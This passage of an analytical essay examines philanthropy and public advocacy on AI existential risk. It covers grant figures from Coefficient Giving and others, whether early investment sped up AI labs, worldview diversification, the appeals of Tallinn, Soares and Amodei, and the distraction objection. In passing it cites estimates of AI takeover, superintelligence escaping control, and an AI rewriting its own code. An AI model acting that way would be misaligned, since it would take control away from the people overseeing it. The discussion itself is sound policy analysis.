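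Suppose a project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is one in 5 million, a third of what a donor would calculate by ignoring the chance of harm. If the chance of success were 50%, the expected reduction would be zero, and at 45% the project would be expected to raise the risk. Few people can tell a 45% chance from a 60% chance when guessing how other companies and governments will respond.

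Malaria nets have uncertain long-run effects too. They change how many people live in a region decades later, and economists disagree about whether that helps or harms later generations. A longtermist can therefore argue that uncertainty about long-run effects is no reason to prefer nets. But a donor who cares mainly about the next few decades can rely on trials that show nets saving children, and has no equally good evidence for any project meant to prevent extinction.

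### The bet on building a field

By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about AI and was leading Open Philanthropy, where he published the case for making it a priority. He put the chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years at 10% or more, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought the work was neglected because few philanthropists were paying for research on how such systems might go wrong. On tractability, he argued that a funder could help create a field by supporting technical research, policy research, and young people who wanted to enter it. Fields take years to grow, so he thought it made sense to start well before the danger was clear.

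Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, summed up the early reasoning as "a low probability, but a really big outcome" in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. This is premise 5. The 2016 argument relied on that premise less than his summary suggests, because a 10% chance of transformative AI is not small, although the chance that a given grant would prevent a disaster was small.

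The funder has since published much about the results of its grants. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* reports that some early grants were old enough to show material signs of impact. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger cites a training programme, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which grew out of a students' side project that received $250,000 in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows. The programme now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 scholars, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security.

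Another grantee, Redwood Research, was one of the outside groups that OpenAI asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Berger told Smith that this kind of infrastructure clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He may well be right, since few companies would pay to set up groups that criticize them, and governments have struggled to keep expert staff.

These examples show that money can train researchers and create organisations that would not otherwise exist. They don't show whether the risk has fallen. Some of the programme's alumni would have entered the field anyway. An investigation after a breach may help prevent another, but only if the company acts on the findings.

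Berger's letter gives a very different kind of evidence for global health. Coefficient Giving believes, based on GiveWell's estimates, that its grants have saved over 100,000 lives. It had committed a little over $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations before 2026, which comes to roughly $10,000 per life without counting any other benefits. GiveWell's estimates could be wrong, but other people can check them against trials and death rates, which nobody can do for AI safety.

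Biosecurity lies somewhere between the two. Coefficient Giving's programme concentrates on protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings that limit the spread of disease, systems that detect unknown pathogens, and the rapid development of medicines and vaccines. It has also supported work on the danger of mirror bacteria. Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving* notes the charge that one funder's money has skewed biosecurity research towards unlikely catastrophes. Respirators and detection systems would also help in an ordinary epidemic, though, so researchers can learn from natural outbreaks whether they work. This partly addresses the lack of feedback, but natural outbreaks can't show whether these defences would stop a pathogen that an attacker designed to get past them.

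### Did the money help to start the race?

Some critics think the funders made the danger worse. If they are right, the "tenth" in the illustration should have a minus sign.

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also took part. All three companies went on to compete at the front of AI development. The charge also covers founders who feared a race and still added competitors to it. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety.

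Open Philanthropy's grant is a weak example of starting the race. OpenAI had existed for over a year when the grant arrived, and in 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than thirty times as much. Tallinn's investments are a stronger example because they came early. Coefficient Giving observed in Stanford Social Innovation Review that the first dollars into a neglected field can go especially far. That would also apply to early money that speeds up something dangerous.

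Research can also backfire. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour, which they hoped would make advanced systems safer. Companies later used the technique to turn raw language models into popular chatbots. It made the models better behaved, but also helped attract the investment that now pays for stronger ones.

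The main reply is that the influence justified the grant. Open Philanthropy's grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky, and the foundation expected the partnership to matter more than the money. He left the board in 2021. Two years later the board removed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days, which suggests that a board seat carried less power than it seemed to. The board might still have prevented smaller mistakes that outsiders never heard about.

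Investors also argue that if they had stayed out, somebody less careful would have taken their place. That is plausible for a company as attractive as Anthropic, but it would mean that their money added little to the company's safety research and that any benefit has to come only from their influence. Tallinn himself said in 2018 that he supported almost only nonprofits, because anyone who pursues both profit and the good of the world has to trade one off against the other.

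Tuna told Forbes India that she and Moskovitz backed OpenAI and Anthropic before it was obvious that AI labs would make money. They own no stake in OpenAI. In early 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a nonprofit vehicle so that any large profit would go to philanthropy and nobody would suspect a conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving goes further with its new investments by normally giving any shares it receives in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). This keeps the funder from profiting when it advises governments on AI.

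Those steps answer the accusation that funders had a motive to go easy on AI companies, but they don't show whether the early money sped up the technology. In the illustration, the $10 billion effort lowers a 5% risk by half a percentage point. If the early investments raised the risk by a tenth of a point, they would cancel a fifth of that reduction. Nobody knows whether they had that large an effect, or whether the companies they helped are safer than those that would otherwise have led the field. Donors today can at least favor grants that wouldn't also make AI more capable.

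### A field that is no longer so neglected

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety has grown rapidly. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of the programme reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. The programme committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Biosecurity grants rose from $30 million to $65 million and then to more than $150 million.

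*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes rough estimates for eleven funders, which add up to about $550 million given to AI safety in 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected in 2026. These totals may count some money twice, because some of the funders give to one another, and they exclude AI companies' own spending on safety. Governments add fairly little. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute leads an international fund, now at £27 million, for research on alignment, or how to make AI do what people intend.

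As total funding grows, each additional dollar increases it by a smaller percentage. If a 1% increase in resources always removes the same share of the risk, a dollar does less than a third as much good once total funding has more than tripled. Saving a life would then cost about $800 instead of $250. That is still cheap, but the cost would keep rising as funding grew.

The price might also fall if the work becomes more productive. Berger writes in his letter that better AI systems have made practical safety research easier, because researchers can now run experiments on systems that resemble the ones they fear. A field with more people can also take on projects that nobody could attempt before. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is now the main limit on the programme's growth, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, a donor who can recruit or train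 good people may do more than one who only adds money.

Coefficient Giving has started making grant decisions faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The funder approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who wants to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, twelve days after first talking to him. Its largest AI safety grant, which Observer reports as "up to $160 million", went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Speed makes sense if transformative AI is only a few years away, but it leaves less time to notice that a grant might backfire, and it won't be clear afterwards whether the grant helped or did harm.

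#### Pledged and spent

The money now promised far exceeds anything the field has received. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, investors valued it at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, which would be worth about $112 billion at the offering price, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. The pledge isn't legally binding. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund.

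OpenAI's parent, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion. The foundation has pledged $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", and at least $1 billion in 2026 to a range of causes, according to Observer. It paid out about $7.6 million in 2024.

| Source | Promised | Committed or paid so far | For AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety programme | Over $1 billion in 2026 | $351 million in 2025, $352 million in August 2026 | All of it |
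| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, including at least $1 billion in 2026 across its causes | $7.6 million in 2024, $40.5 million to community groups in 2025 | None in 2025, about $250 million expected in 2026 |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their shares, about $112 billion | No published total | No fixed share |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, about $75 billion at the listing | None announced | No fixed share |

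Much of this money will go to causes other than existential threats. The OpenAI Foundation's work on resilience covers biological threats and the safety of AI models, but also cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Its other priorities include curing diseases and helping communities. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic has mentioned the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use of its fund, and says its own safety research will continue inside the company. In October, The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new 'public good' fund* reported that the plan needed stockholder approval and that any later additions would be at the board's discretion.

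Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) explains why such forecasts are fragile. Predicting how much money will reach global health requires multiplying the value of very volatile shares by the fraction their owners will soon give away and the fraction of those gifts that will go to health. The same method works for AI safety. Suppose the founders' $112 billion falls by half, they give away 10% of the rest each year, and a quarter of that goes to AI safety. The field would receive $1.4 billion a year, a little less than the total expected from all funders in 2026. If only a twentieth went to AI safety, the field would receive $280 million a year.

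Anthropic's share price can move quickly. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the same pledge at about $38 billion, a third of its value at the listing. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Charities also remember the Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. When his exchange collapsed in 2022, organisations lost grants they were counting on, and some had to return money. Anthropic has real revenue, so a fall in its share price would not force charities to return earlier gifts.

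A crash would still hit many AI safety funders at once. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), the founder of the funding platform Manifund, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted got an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have also tied much of their wealth to AI. Another commenter thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled.

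That is somewhat reassuring about the danger from future systems, but not about the supervision of existing ones. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, objects that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. The new money may also leave parts of the field neglected. Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, expects little of it to reach groups such as PauseAI and MIRI, which want to stop or restrict the companies' work. A donor without ties to the industry may find neglected projects there, but funding them would help only if they lower the risk.

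### Dividing the budget between worldviews

A large funder can support work on both extinction risks and malaria. Since 2016, Open Philanthropy and its successor, Coefficient Giving, have practised worldview diversification, which means dividing a budget among several plausible views of what does the most good. Open Philanthropy explained that it could instead have spent everything on its best guess, whether that was global health, animal welfare or catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview diversification* lists four broad worldviews that guide its grants today. One, Global Health and Wellbeing, favours evidence, feedback and measurable gains, often for some of the world's poorest people. Another focuses on global catastrophic risks.

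Ordinary expected value reasoning would often reject such a split. Suppose a funder gives 1% credence to a view on which a dollar for AI safety does a million times as much good as a dollar for nets, and 99% to a view on which nets do ten times as much good as AI safety. If a dollar for the worse option does one unit of good on each view, the expected good per dollar is about 10,000 units for AI safety and about ten for nets. The whole budget would go to AI safety because the first view claims such a large benefit, even though the funder is 99% sure that view is wrong.

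Under worldview diversification, a funder instead sets aside money for each view. One reason is that the million and the ten may not be measured on the same scale, since what counts as good differs between the two views. Another is that the best opportunities in any field run out, so a second billion dollars for AI safety will probably do less than the first. The second reason applies mainly to large funders. A person giving $1,000 is unlikely to use up the good projects in either field, and would need some other reason to split the gift.

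The method's weakness is that a funder can't use it to decide where to divide the money. In his letter, Berger writes that Coefficient Giving tries to make the last dollar in each area do about the same amount of good, but still faces some zero-sum choices between worldviews. Within global health, it can compare grants by the cost of a healthy year of life, but it has no comparable measure for weighing such a year against a small change in the risk from AI.

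In 2025, the funder gave AI safety and biosecurity about $416 million out of a little over $1 billion, or around 40%. For 2026, it expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, has already committed more than $150 million to biosecurity, and has set aside $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations. These three sums alone exceed the $2 billion total that Smith reported in September. AI safety and biosecurity make up slightly more than half of the three sums, but probably about half or less of the whole budget, since the funder also supports farm animal welfare, scientific research and other health work.

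Funding for global health has been growing too. GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Coefficient Giving announced in 2026 that its largest grant, $276 million given jointly with GiveWell, would buy malaria nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. To spend so much, Coefficient Giving has lowered its standard for health grants and will now pay $100 for a year of healthy life, up from about $50.

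Expectations about AI contributed to this increase. Tuna and Moskovitz's advisers think advanced AI, if handled safely, could make the world so much richer that poor countries will need less help later, which is a reason to give now. They also expect new money from other donors, so they want to fund the cheapest projects first and help charities grow. Coefficient Giving calls the $1 billion for GiveWell a one-off surge, but plans to keep expanding its AI work as long as it finds good projects. If both plans hold, catastrophic risks will take a larger share of its budget after 2026, even though nobody has measured how much its earlier spending lowered those risks.

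## How founders and funders have defended the case in public

Donors can pay for safety research, but they can't pass laws or order a company to stop training a model. Advocates have therefore taken their case to engineers, officials and voters through talks, interviews, open letters and a popular book. Over time they have spoken less about the enormous number of people who might live in the future and more about the danger to people alive now, and many have stopped describing the disaster as unlikely.

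Tallinn never thought an AI disaster very unlikely. ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*, an Estonian summary of a Wall Street Journal profile, describes a 2011 phone call in which he told Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, that he put the chance of dying in such a disaster at 10% or more. Since then he has mainly changed how he makes the argument and whom he asks to act on it.

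### Tallinn's case from 2018 to 2026

At a conference in San Francisco in 2018, Tallinn said that people who wanted to look respectable could discuss AI's effects on society, such as lost jobs, but nothing stranger. He hoped to widen the discussion by presenting AI as an environmental danger. He argued that people would die within minutes if the temperature changed by a hundred degrees, and that an AI would have no reason to keep the planet comfortable for them. He also thought this framing would help diplomacy, because governments that can't agree about human rights all need a habitable planet.

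Tallinn defended premise 2, that the danger is real, without relying on future generations. He said, half-jokingly, that he saw a "very significant probability" that the human economy would not survive human-level AI. His money would then be worthless, he said, so he had decided to give it away faster. He gave no figure for the probability of extinction.

In 2020 Jaan Tallinn told CNBC that humanity had a one in six chance of not surviving the century. Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* notes that he drew on Ord's work for this figure, which covers every existential risk and not only AI. The number in Tallinn's interviews is therefore not independent of the one in Ord's book.

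On the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2021, Tallinn ranked nuclear war below AI for Parfit's reason, that some people would probably survive and rebuild civilisation. He also borrowed Ord's idea that dying out would let down our ancestors, who built the modern world despite hard lives. He described AI as an existential risk within "the next 10 or 50 years", and put it first partly because AI can help people manage the other risks if they get it right, whereas people who prevent an engineered pandemic still have to deal with AI.

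This argument supports premise 3, that extra effort can help, but it works only if safe AI arrives before some other catastrophe and its owners use it to reduce the remaining dangers. It could also be a reason to build AI sooner, which Tallinn does not want.

At that time Tallinn preferred to persuade engineers privately. He joked that he invested in AI companies so that he could "hang around in their kitchens" and talk about the danger. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies refused, the letter said, governments should impose a pause. No pause followed, and Tallinn told Manifold in 2026 that the organisers had set a deadline partly to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without government action.

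Tallinn discussed the letter in the Future of Life Institute's *Special* podcast episode. According to Briefy's *Special*, a machine-generated summary of the interview, he put the chance of a life-ending catastrophe at 1–50% for each generation of AI. Over five generations, the total risk would be about 5% at the low end and about 97% at the high end. Someone who accepts the whole range could support almost any policy from modest precautions to a complete ban.

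In the 2026 Manifold interview, Tallinn described a game with four players. AI companies have little freedom, because each has to release its best model quickly to keep attracting money. The US government is the most powerful player but gets much of its economic advantage from those companies. He finds China's public statements reasonable but can't tell what lies behind them, and he thinks the rest of the world is "asleep at the wheel". *Jaan Tallinn warns of extinction in the next few years* (Webb, 2026) reports that he told the BBC in December that AI could cause human extinction in the next few years unless governments regulate it and keep it under human control.

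Other people in the field have also turned towards governments. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked people due to attend which kinds of work most needed more resources. Respondents could choose up to three. Advocacy and policy were among the most popular choices, while only 15% chose technical safety research. Perhaps respondents thought research already had enough money, or doubted that it could succeed without laws to slow AI companies down.

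### One sentence in 2023 and a book in 2025

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of AI wiping out humanity should be "a global priority" alongside other risks to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Tallinn, Moskovitz and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

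The sentence contains no probability, no mention of future generations and no request to anyone in particular. Someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it. Signatories endorsed premise 2 and the modest form of the conclusion, that the danger deserves serious attention. They compared AI with other possible catastrophes, not with malaria or biased software, so they could sign without putting extinction ahead of near-term concerns. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, said societies can manage several risks at once and described the choice as "yes/and".

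Chace, in *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*, reports that the Future of Life Institute's leaders considered AI orders of magnitude more serious than all other risks combined, and calls this view controversial. Ord's figures don't support it. He attributes about 10 percentage points of a 17% total risk to AI, which makes AI roughly one and a half times as dangerous as everything else. If AI were a hundred times as dangerous, a 10% risk from AI would imply only 0.1% from all other causes, but Ord puts engineered pandemics alone at about 3%.

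In an essay written in January for Imagining the Digital Future (2026), the author goes further, asking for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. The author thinks extinction could be more likely than not, and calls preventing it an "overriding priority" because other efforts at resilience would be meaningless if humanity died out. That last argument would apply to any possible cause of extinction, however improbable. But a new hospital would be valuable in every future where humanity survives, so whether preventing extinction should come first still depends on how likely extinction is.

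Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a more specific case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence built with anything like present methods. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so the two argue that nobody can choose a superintelligent system's goals, and that a system with strange goals would use the resources people need to stay alive. They ask governments to agree to a worldwide halt. Anyone who accepts their argument can reach the conclusion without premise 5 or a large future population.

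Their claim of near-certain death applies only if somebody builds superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* (2026) reports that Soares puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 50% and has stopped saving for retirement. If superintelligence had a 95% chance of killing everyone, a total risk of 50% would imply about a 53% chance that somebody builds it within ten years. A critic could reject Soares's figure by doubting either that superintelligence would be so deadly or that it will be built so soon.

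In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Yascha Mounk, a political scientist who interviewed Soares, says he found him too gloomy about technology but too hopeful that governments would stop it. His doubt about governments concerns premise 3. If countries can't agree on a halt, proving that the danger is enormous won't make a campaign for one succeed. But a campaign wouldn't need good odds to be worthwhile. If everyone's death were otherwise 95% likely, a one in a thousand chance of preventing it would save 7.6 million expected lives among people now alive.

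### The alarm of autumn 2026

Public interest in the risk of extinction faded after 2023. More than 30,000 people had signed the pause letter, but the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* observed in March 2026 that people then moved on and started using AI for work, school and children's parties.

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His colleague Hubinger publicly supported him and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Axios also collected older estimates of the risk. Hinton had given a 10–20% chance of extinction, and Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20%. Amodei had said in 2025 that there was a 25%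 chance of things going "really, really badly", which may include outcomes well short of extinction.

A few days later, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Employees used the same verb in the title of their 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing is a much smaller demand than the halt Soares wants, because a company can slow down and still intend to build superintelligence. Amodei's proposals rest on premise 3, since they would be pointless if extra time and scrutiny couldn't make AI safer.

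Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who joined the company's board in September, has also given a timeframe for his warnings. In 2023 he spoke of "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after human-level AI arrives (Fortune, 2023), but did not say when that would be. In November 2026 he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The two figures are compatible, because human-level AI might not arrive within a year, and a takeover need not kill everyone. Christiano wants AI companies to stop some of their work on algorithms "right now".

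The table shows how the main appeals differ.

| Appeal | What it mainly defends | Stated probability | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn's conference talk, 2018 | The danger is real (premise 2) | None for extinction | Donors, researchers and governments |
| Tallinn's podcast interview, 2021 | AI comes first because it affects other risks (premises 2 and 3) | None, but one in six for all risks in 2020 | AI researchers and companies |
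| Pause letter, 2023 | The danger is real and a pause would help (premises 2 and 3) | None | AI companies, then governments |
| Statement on AI Risk, 2023 | The danger deserves serious attention (premise 2) | None | Nobody named |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book, 2025 | Superintelligence would kill everyone, and only a halt would help (premises 2 and 3) | Near certainty if someone builds it | Governments |
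| Amodei's essay, 2026 | Slower progress would be safer (premise 3) | 25% for a very bad outcome, from a 2025 interview | AI companies and governments |
| Tallinn's BBC interview, 2026 | The danger is close (premise 2) | No figure, but possible in the next few years | Governments |

### From later generations to "we and our children"

Bostrom argued in 2013 that a tiny reduction in existential risk could be worth more than saving a billion lives, because so many people might live in the future. Recent public appeals rarely use that argument. In September 2026, Tallinn made an appeal that parents can respond to even if they have no opinion about population ethics. He said that if more people spoke up about the danger, "we and our children will all stand a better chance of surviving", according to ERR News' *WSJ*.

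Another popular appeal compares AI to an aeroplane. *Video Link*, a forum post, transcribes a television interview in which the technology critic Aza Raskin asks viewers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone. He based the comparison on a survey in which nearly half of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. Most viewers would refuse to board, and they wouldn't need to consider future generations to decide.

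Raskin's comparison of AI to a plane makes the evidence sound firmer than it is. Aircraft engineers can calculate stresses and study past crashes, whereas the researchers in the survey were guessing about machines that nobody had built. Axios makes a similar point about AI companies, where a 10% figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The plane comparison also makes refusing look easy, since a passenger who doesn't board loses only a trip. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Like Raskin's, his comparison counts only people alive today, but it can support going ahead. Which comparison fits better depends on how much people would lose by waiting. Raskin's reflects the fact that people can't opt out if a company decides to go ahead, which Bostrom's leaves out because a patient can refuse surgery.

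The change is one of emphasis. Tallinn was already worried about his own death in 2011, and many advocates still care about the distant future. Someone can sincerely hold both concerns and lead with the one more people share. But the two concerns may support different policies. If only people alive today count, Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test limits how much a government should spend, while an advocate privately thinking of 10^16 future lives may want it to spend far more.

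### Does "low-probability" still describe what advocates believe?

People who make this case about AI mostly don't describe the threat as unlikely. In the February 2026 survey of people due to attend the summit, 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, the lowest answer was at least 5%, and nine respondents put the chance at 70% or higher. David Krueger, who first proposed the one-sentence format of the 2023 statement, said in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that on the current trajectory the end of humanity was "more likely than not".

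These people don't represent AI experts in general, because few would attend such a summit unless they already thought the danger was serious. One critic also objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of beliefs, and had given them essays promoting some of those beliefs. The attendees' answers are therefore poor evidence about the size of the risk, but they are good evidence that the leading advocates of this case are not betting on a tiny probability.

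The phrase still fits some other claims. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by AI this century was well under 1%. Even Ord puts the risk from engineered pathogens far below the risk from AI. The chance that a particular donation will prevent a catastrophe is usually tiny, even when the catastrophe itself is likely.

Advocates who say "likely and soon" need premise 5 much less and can rely on the weaker version of premise 1, which counts only the deaths of people alive today. But they have more to prove under premise 2 and are more likely to look foolish. If the risk is 50% over ten years and the same in each year, humanity has about an 81% chance of surviving the next three years, so its survival until 2029 would be only weak evidence against Soares. Voters are unlikely to see it that way, and may remember only that someone predicted the end of the world and it didn't happen.

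### The distraction objection

Many critics think talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. In March 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two of their co-authors answered the pause letter within days. They objected that it concentrated on imagined risks and ignored the exploitation of workers, the mass copying of people's data and the growing power of a few companies. They wanted regulators to require transparency and hold companies responsible for what their systems do.

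That June, a *Nature* editorial argued that warnings of an AI doomsday help the industry in two ways. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the warnings encourage countries to race for a technology that sounds all-powerful, and they let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation. The editorial proposed discussing the risks that AI poses now.

Tallinn saw this dispute during two years on a European Commission expert group on AI. He told the Future of Life Institute podcast that people working on current systems accused those focused on future ones of falling for science fiction, and the latter replied that work on current systems would soon be irrelevant. He regretted the rivalry because he thought both groups should be interested in subjects such as transparency.

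#### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the objection in a 2025 paper in *PNAS*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic threat, some read about its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and some read about its benefits. All then reported how much various risks concerned them.

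The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. Participants in every group were still much more worried about present harms than about extinction. These results are strong evidence against a simple version of the objection, that frightening stories about the future make people forget about the present.

But people who rate their worries one at a time can call every danger very serious, while a politician with one free afternoon for AI has to rank them. Coleman and colleagues found that preventing extinction did much worse when Americans ranked it against other issues than when they considered it alone. The experiments also tested a few headlines, while the critics were complaining about years of speeches, summits and news coverage.

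#### The objection premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the objection as two premises. The first is that discussing existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that if such discussion has these effects, it distracts people from present harms.

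They find little evidence for the first premise. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that growth more simply than fear does. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing dangers down. Companies still respond to present embarrassments, as Google did when it withdrew an image generator that had produced biased and historically false pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

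They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention isn't always fixed. Interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as fear of extinction rose, and a rule aimed at one kind of harm may reduce the other. They accept that some conflicts are real. For example, removing biased material from training data may help with discrimination but do little to stop a system from escaping control.

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. That is a reason to check the argument carefully. It has a gap, because even if ChatGPT could explain the investment, fear of extinction may still have contributed to it. The Californian example is also weaker than it first appears. Newsom's veto shows that he hadn't put catastrophic risks first, but legislators, their staff and lobbyists had already spent months on the bill.

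Neither the experiments nor this analysis measured whether work on existential threats takes time, money or staff away from near-term concerns. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the hours legislatures spent on each kind of risk, the grants and staff each received, and how those resources would otherwise have been used. A foundation that moves $10 million from algorithmic bias to AI control takes money away from work on bias, even if voters are as worried about bias as before, but a donor who would never have supported work on bias does not. The evidence so far weakens the claim that the public is being distracted, but leaves open whether budgets and lawmakers' time are being diverted.

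#### One remedy for both

Some critics make a more constructive argument, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty. These critics say AI becomes dangerous when people build it carelessly, trust it too much or use it maliciously. They argue that society has good reasons to prevent those failures anyway, so it needn't spend much on superintelligence scenarios.

The argument gives advocates of both causes something to work on together, such as reporting accidents or holding companies liable. But someone still has to study the extreme scenarios to learn which human failures could lead to them. Rules that stop a bank from using a biased program might not stop a researcher from giving an AI too much freedom to rewrite its own code. The argument can also be taken too far, because almost any disaster would count as a human failure if we traced it back far enough, and then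 the argument would no longer help anyone decide what to do.

### Who profits from the warning

Gebru has also criticized the people who warn about AI, pointing out that some of them have put billions of dollars into building it. A warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power, and strict regulation may burden small competitors more than large companies. According to Axios, many people took Hubinger's post for "fear marketing" because it appeared weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Others called it a communications disaster. These readings conflict, because a post that frightened investors away would have failed as marketing.

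In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering. He and his allies see the alarm as a campaign, funded by a few rich donors and a company, that has led to state regulation. A handful of donors do pay for much of the field, but nearly every political cause has donors, including causes that turned out to be justified, such as the campaign against smoking. A claim's funding is a reason to check it, and opponents of AI regulation also have money at stake.

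Tallinn is the obvious target for this criticism. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* reports that he invested about $60 million in Anthropic and that his shares were worth $15.6 billion at the offering price, about 260 times as much. He admitted the tension to the Wall Street Journal, saying that it was great to have a company focused on safety but that it was also "proliferation".

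He began warning people ten years before Anthropic existed, so his profits from it can't explain why he started. People familiar with the investment also told CNBC that he hadn't expected to make money from it, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. The regulation he now asks for could reduce the value of his shares. His stake may still affect which remedies and companies he favours. On Manifold he praised Anthropic for holding back its most capable model, Mythos, and a reader has more reason to discount that praise than his 2011 warning.

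NDTV Profit also reports that Anthropic acknowledges possible existential risks in its share offering documents. This is weak evidence about the company's motives, because firms routinely list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits.

The same person can also be both sincerely afraid and self-interested. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind, told Persuasion that DeepMind's scientific founders met at a safety lecture, and that the founders of OpenAI and then Anthropic promised that their company would be safer than the one before. He thinks these founders accept the danger for the same reason other people accept new technology, because they are excited as well as afraid.

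Motives matter most when someone asks us to trust their judgement. A warning from someone who profits from alarm is weaker evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is absent. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a serious danger exists. An insider who profits from alarm has a 90% chance of issuing a warning if the danger is real and a 60% chance if it isn't. The warning should raise the reader's estimate to about 7%. If the insider had nothing to gain and only a 10% chance of warning if the danger weren't real, the estimate should rise to about 32%.

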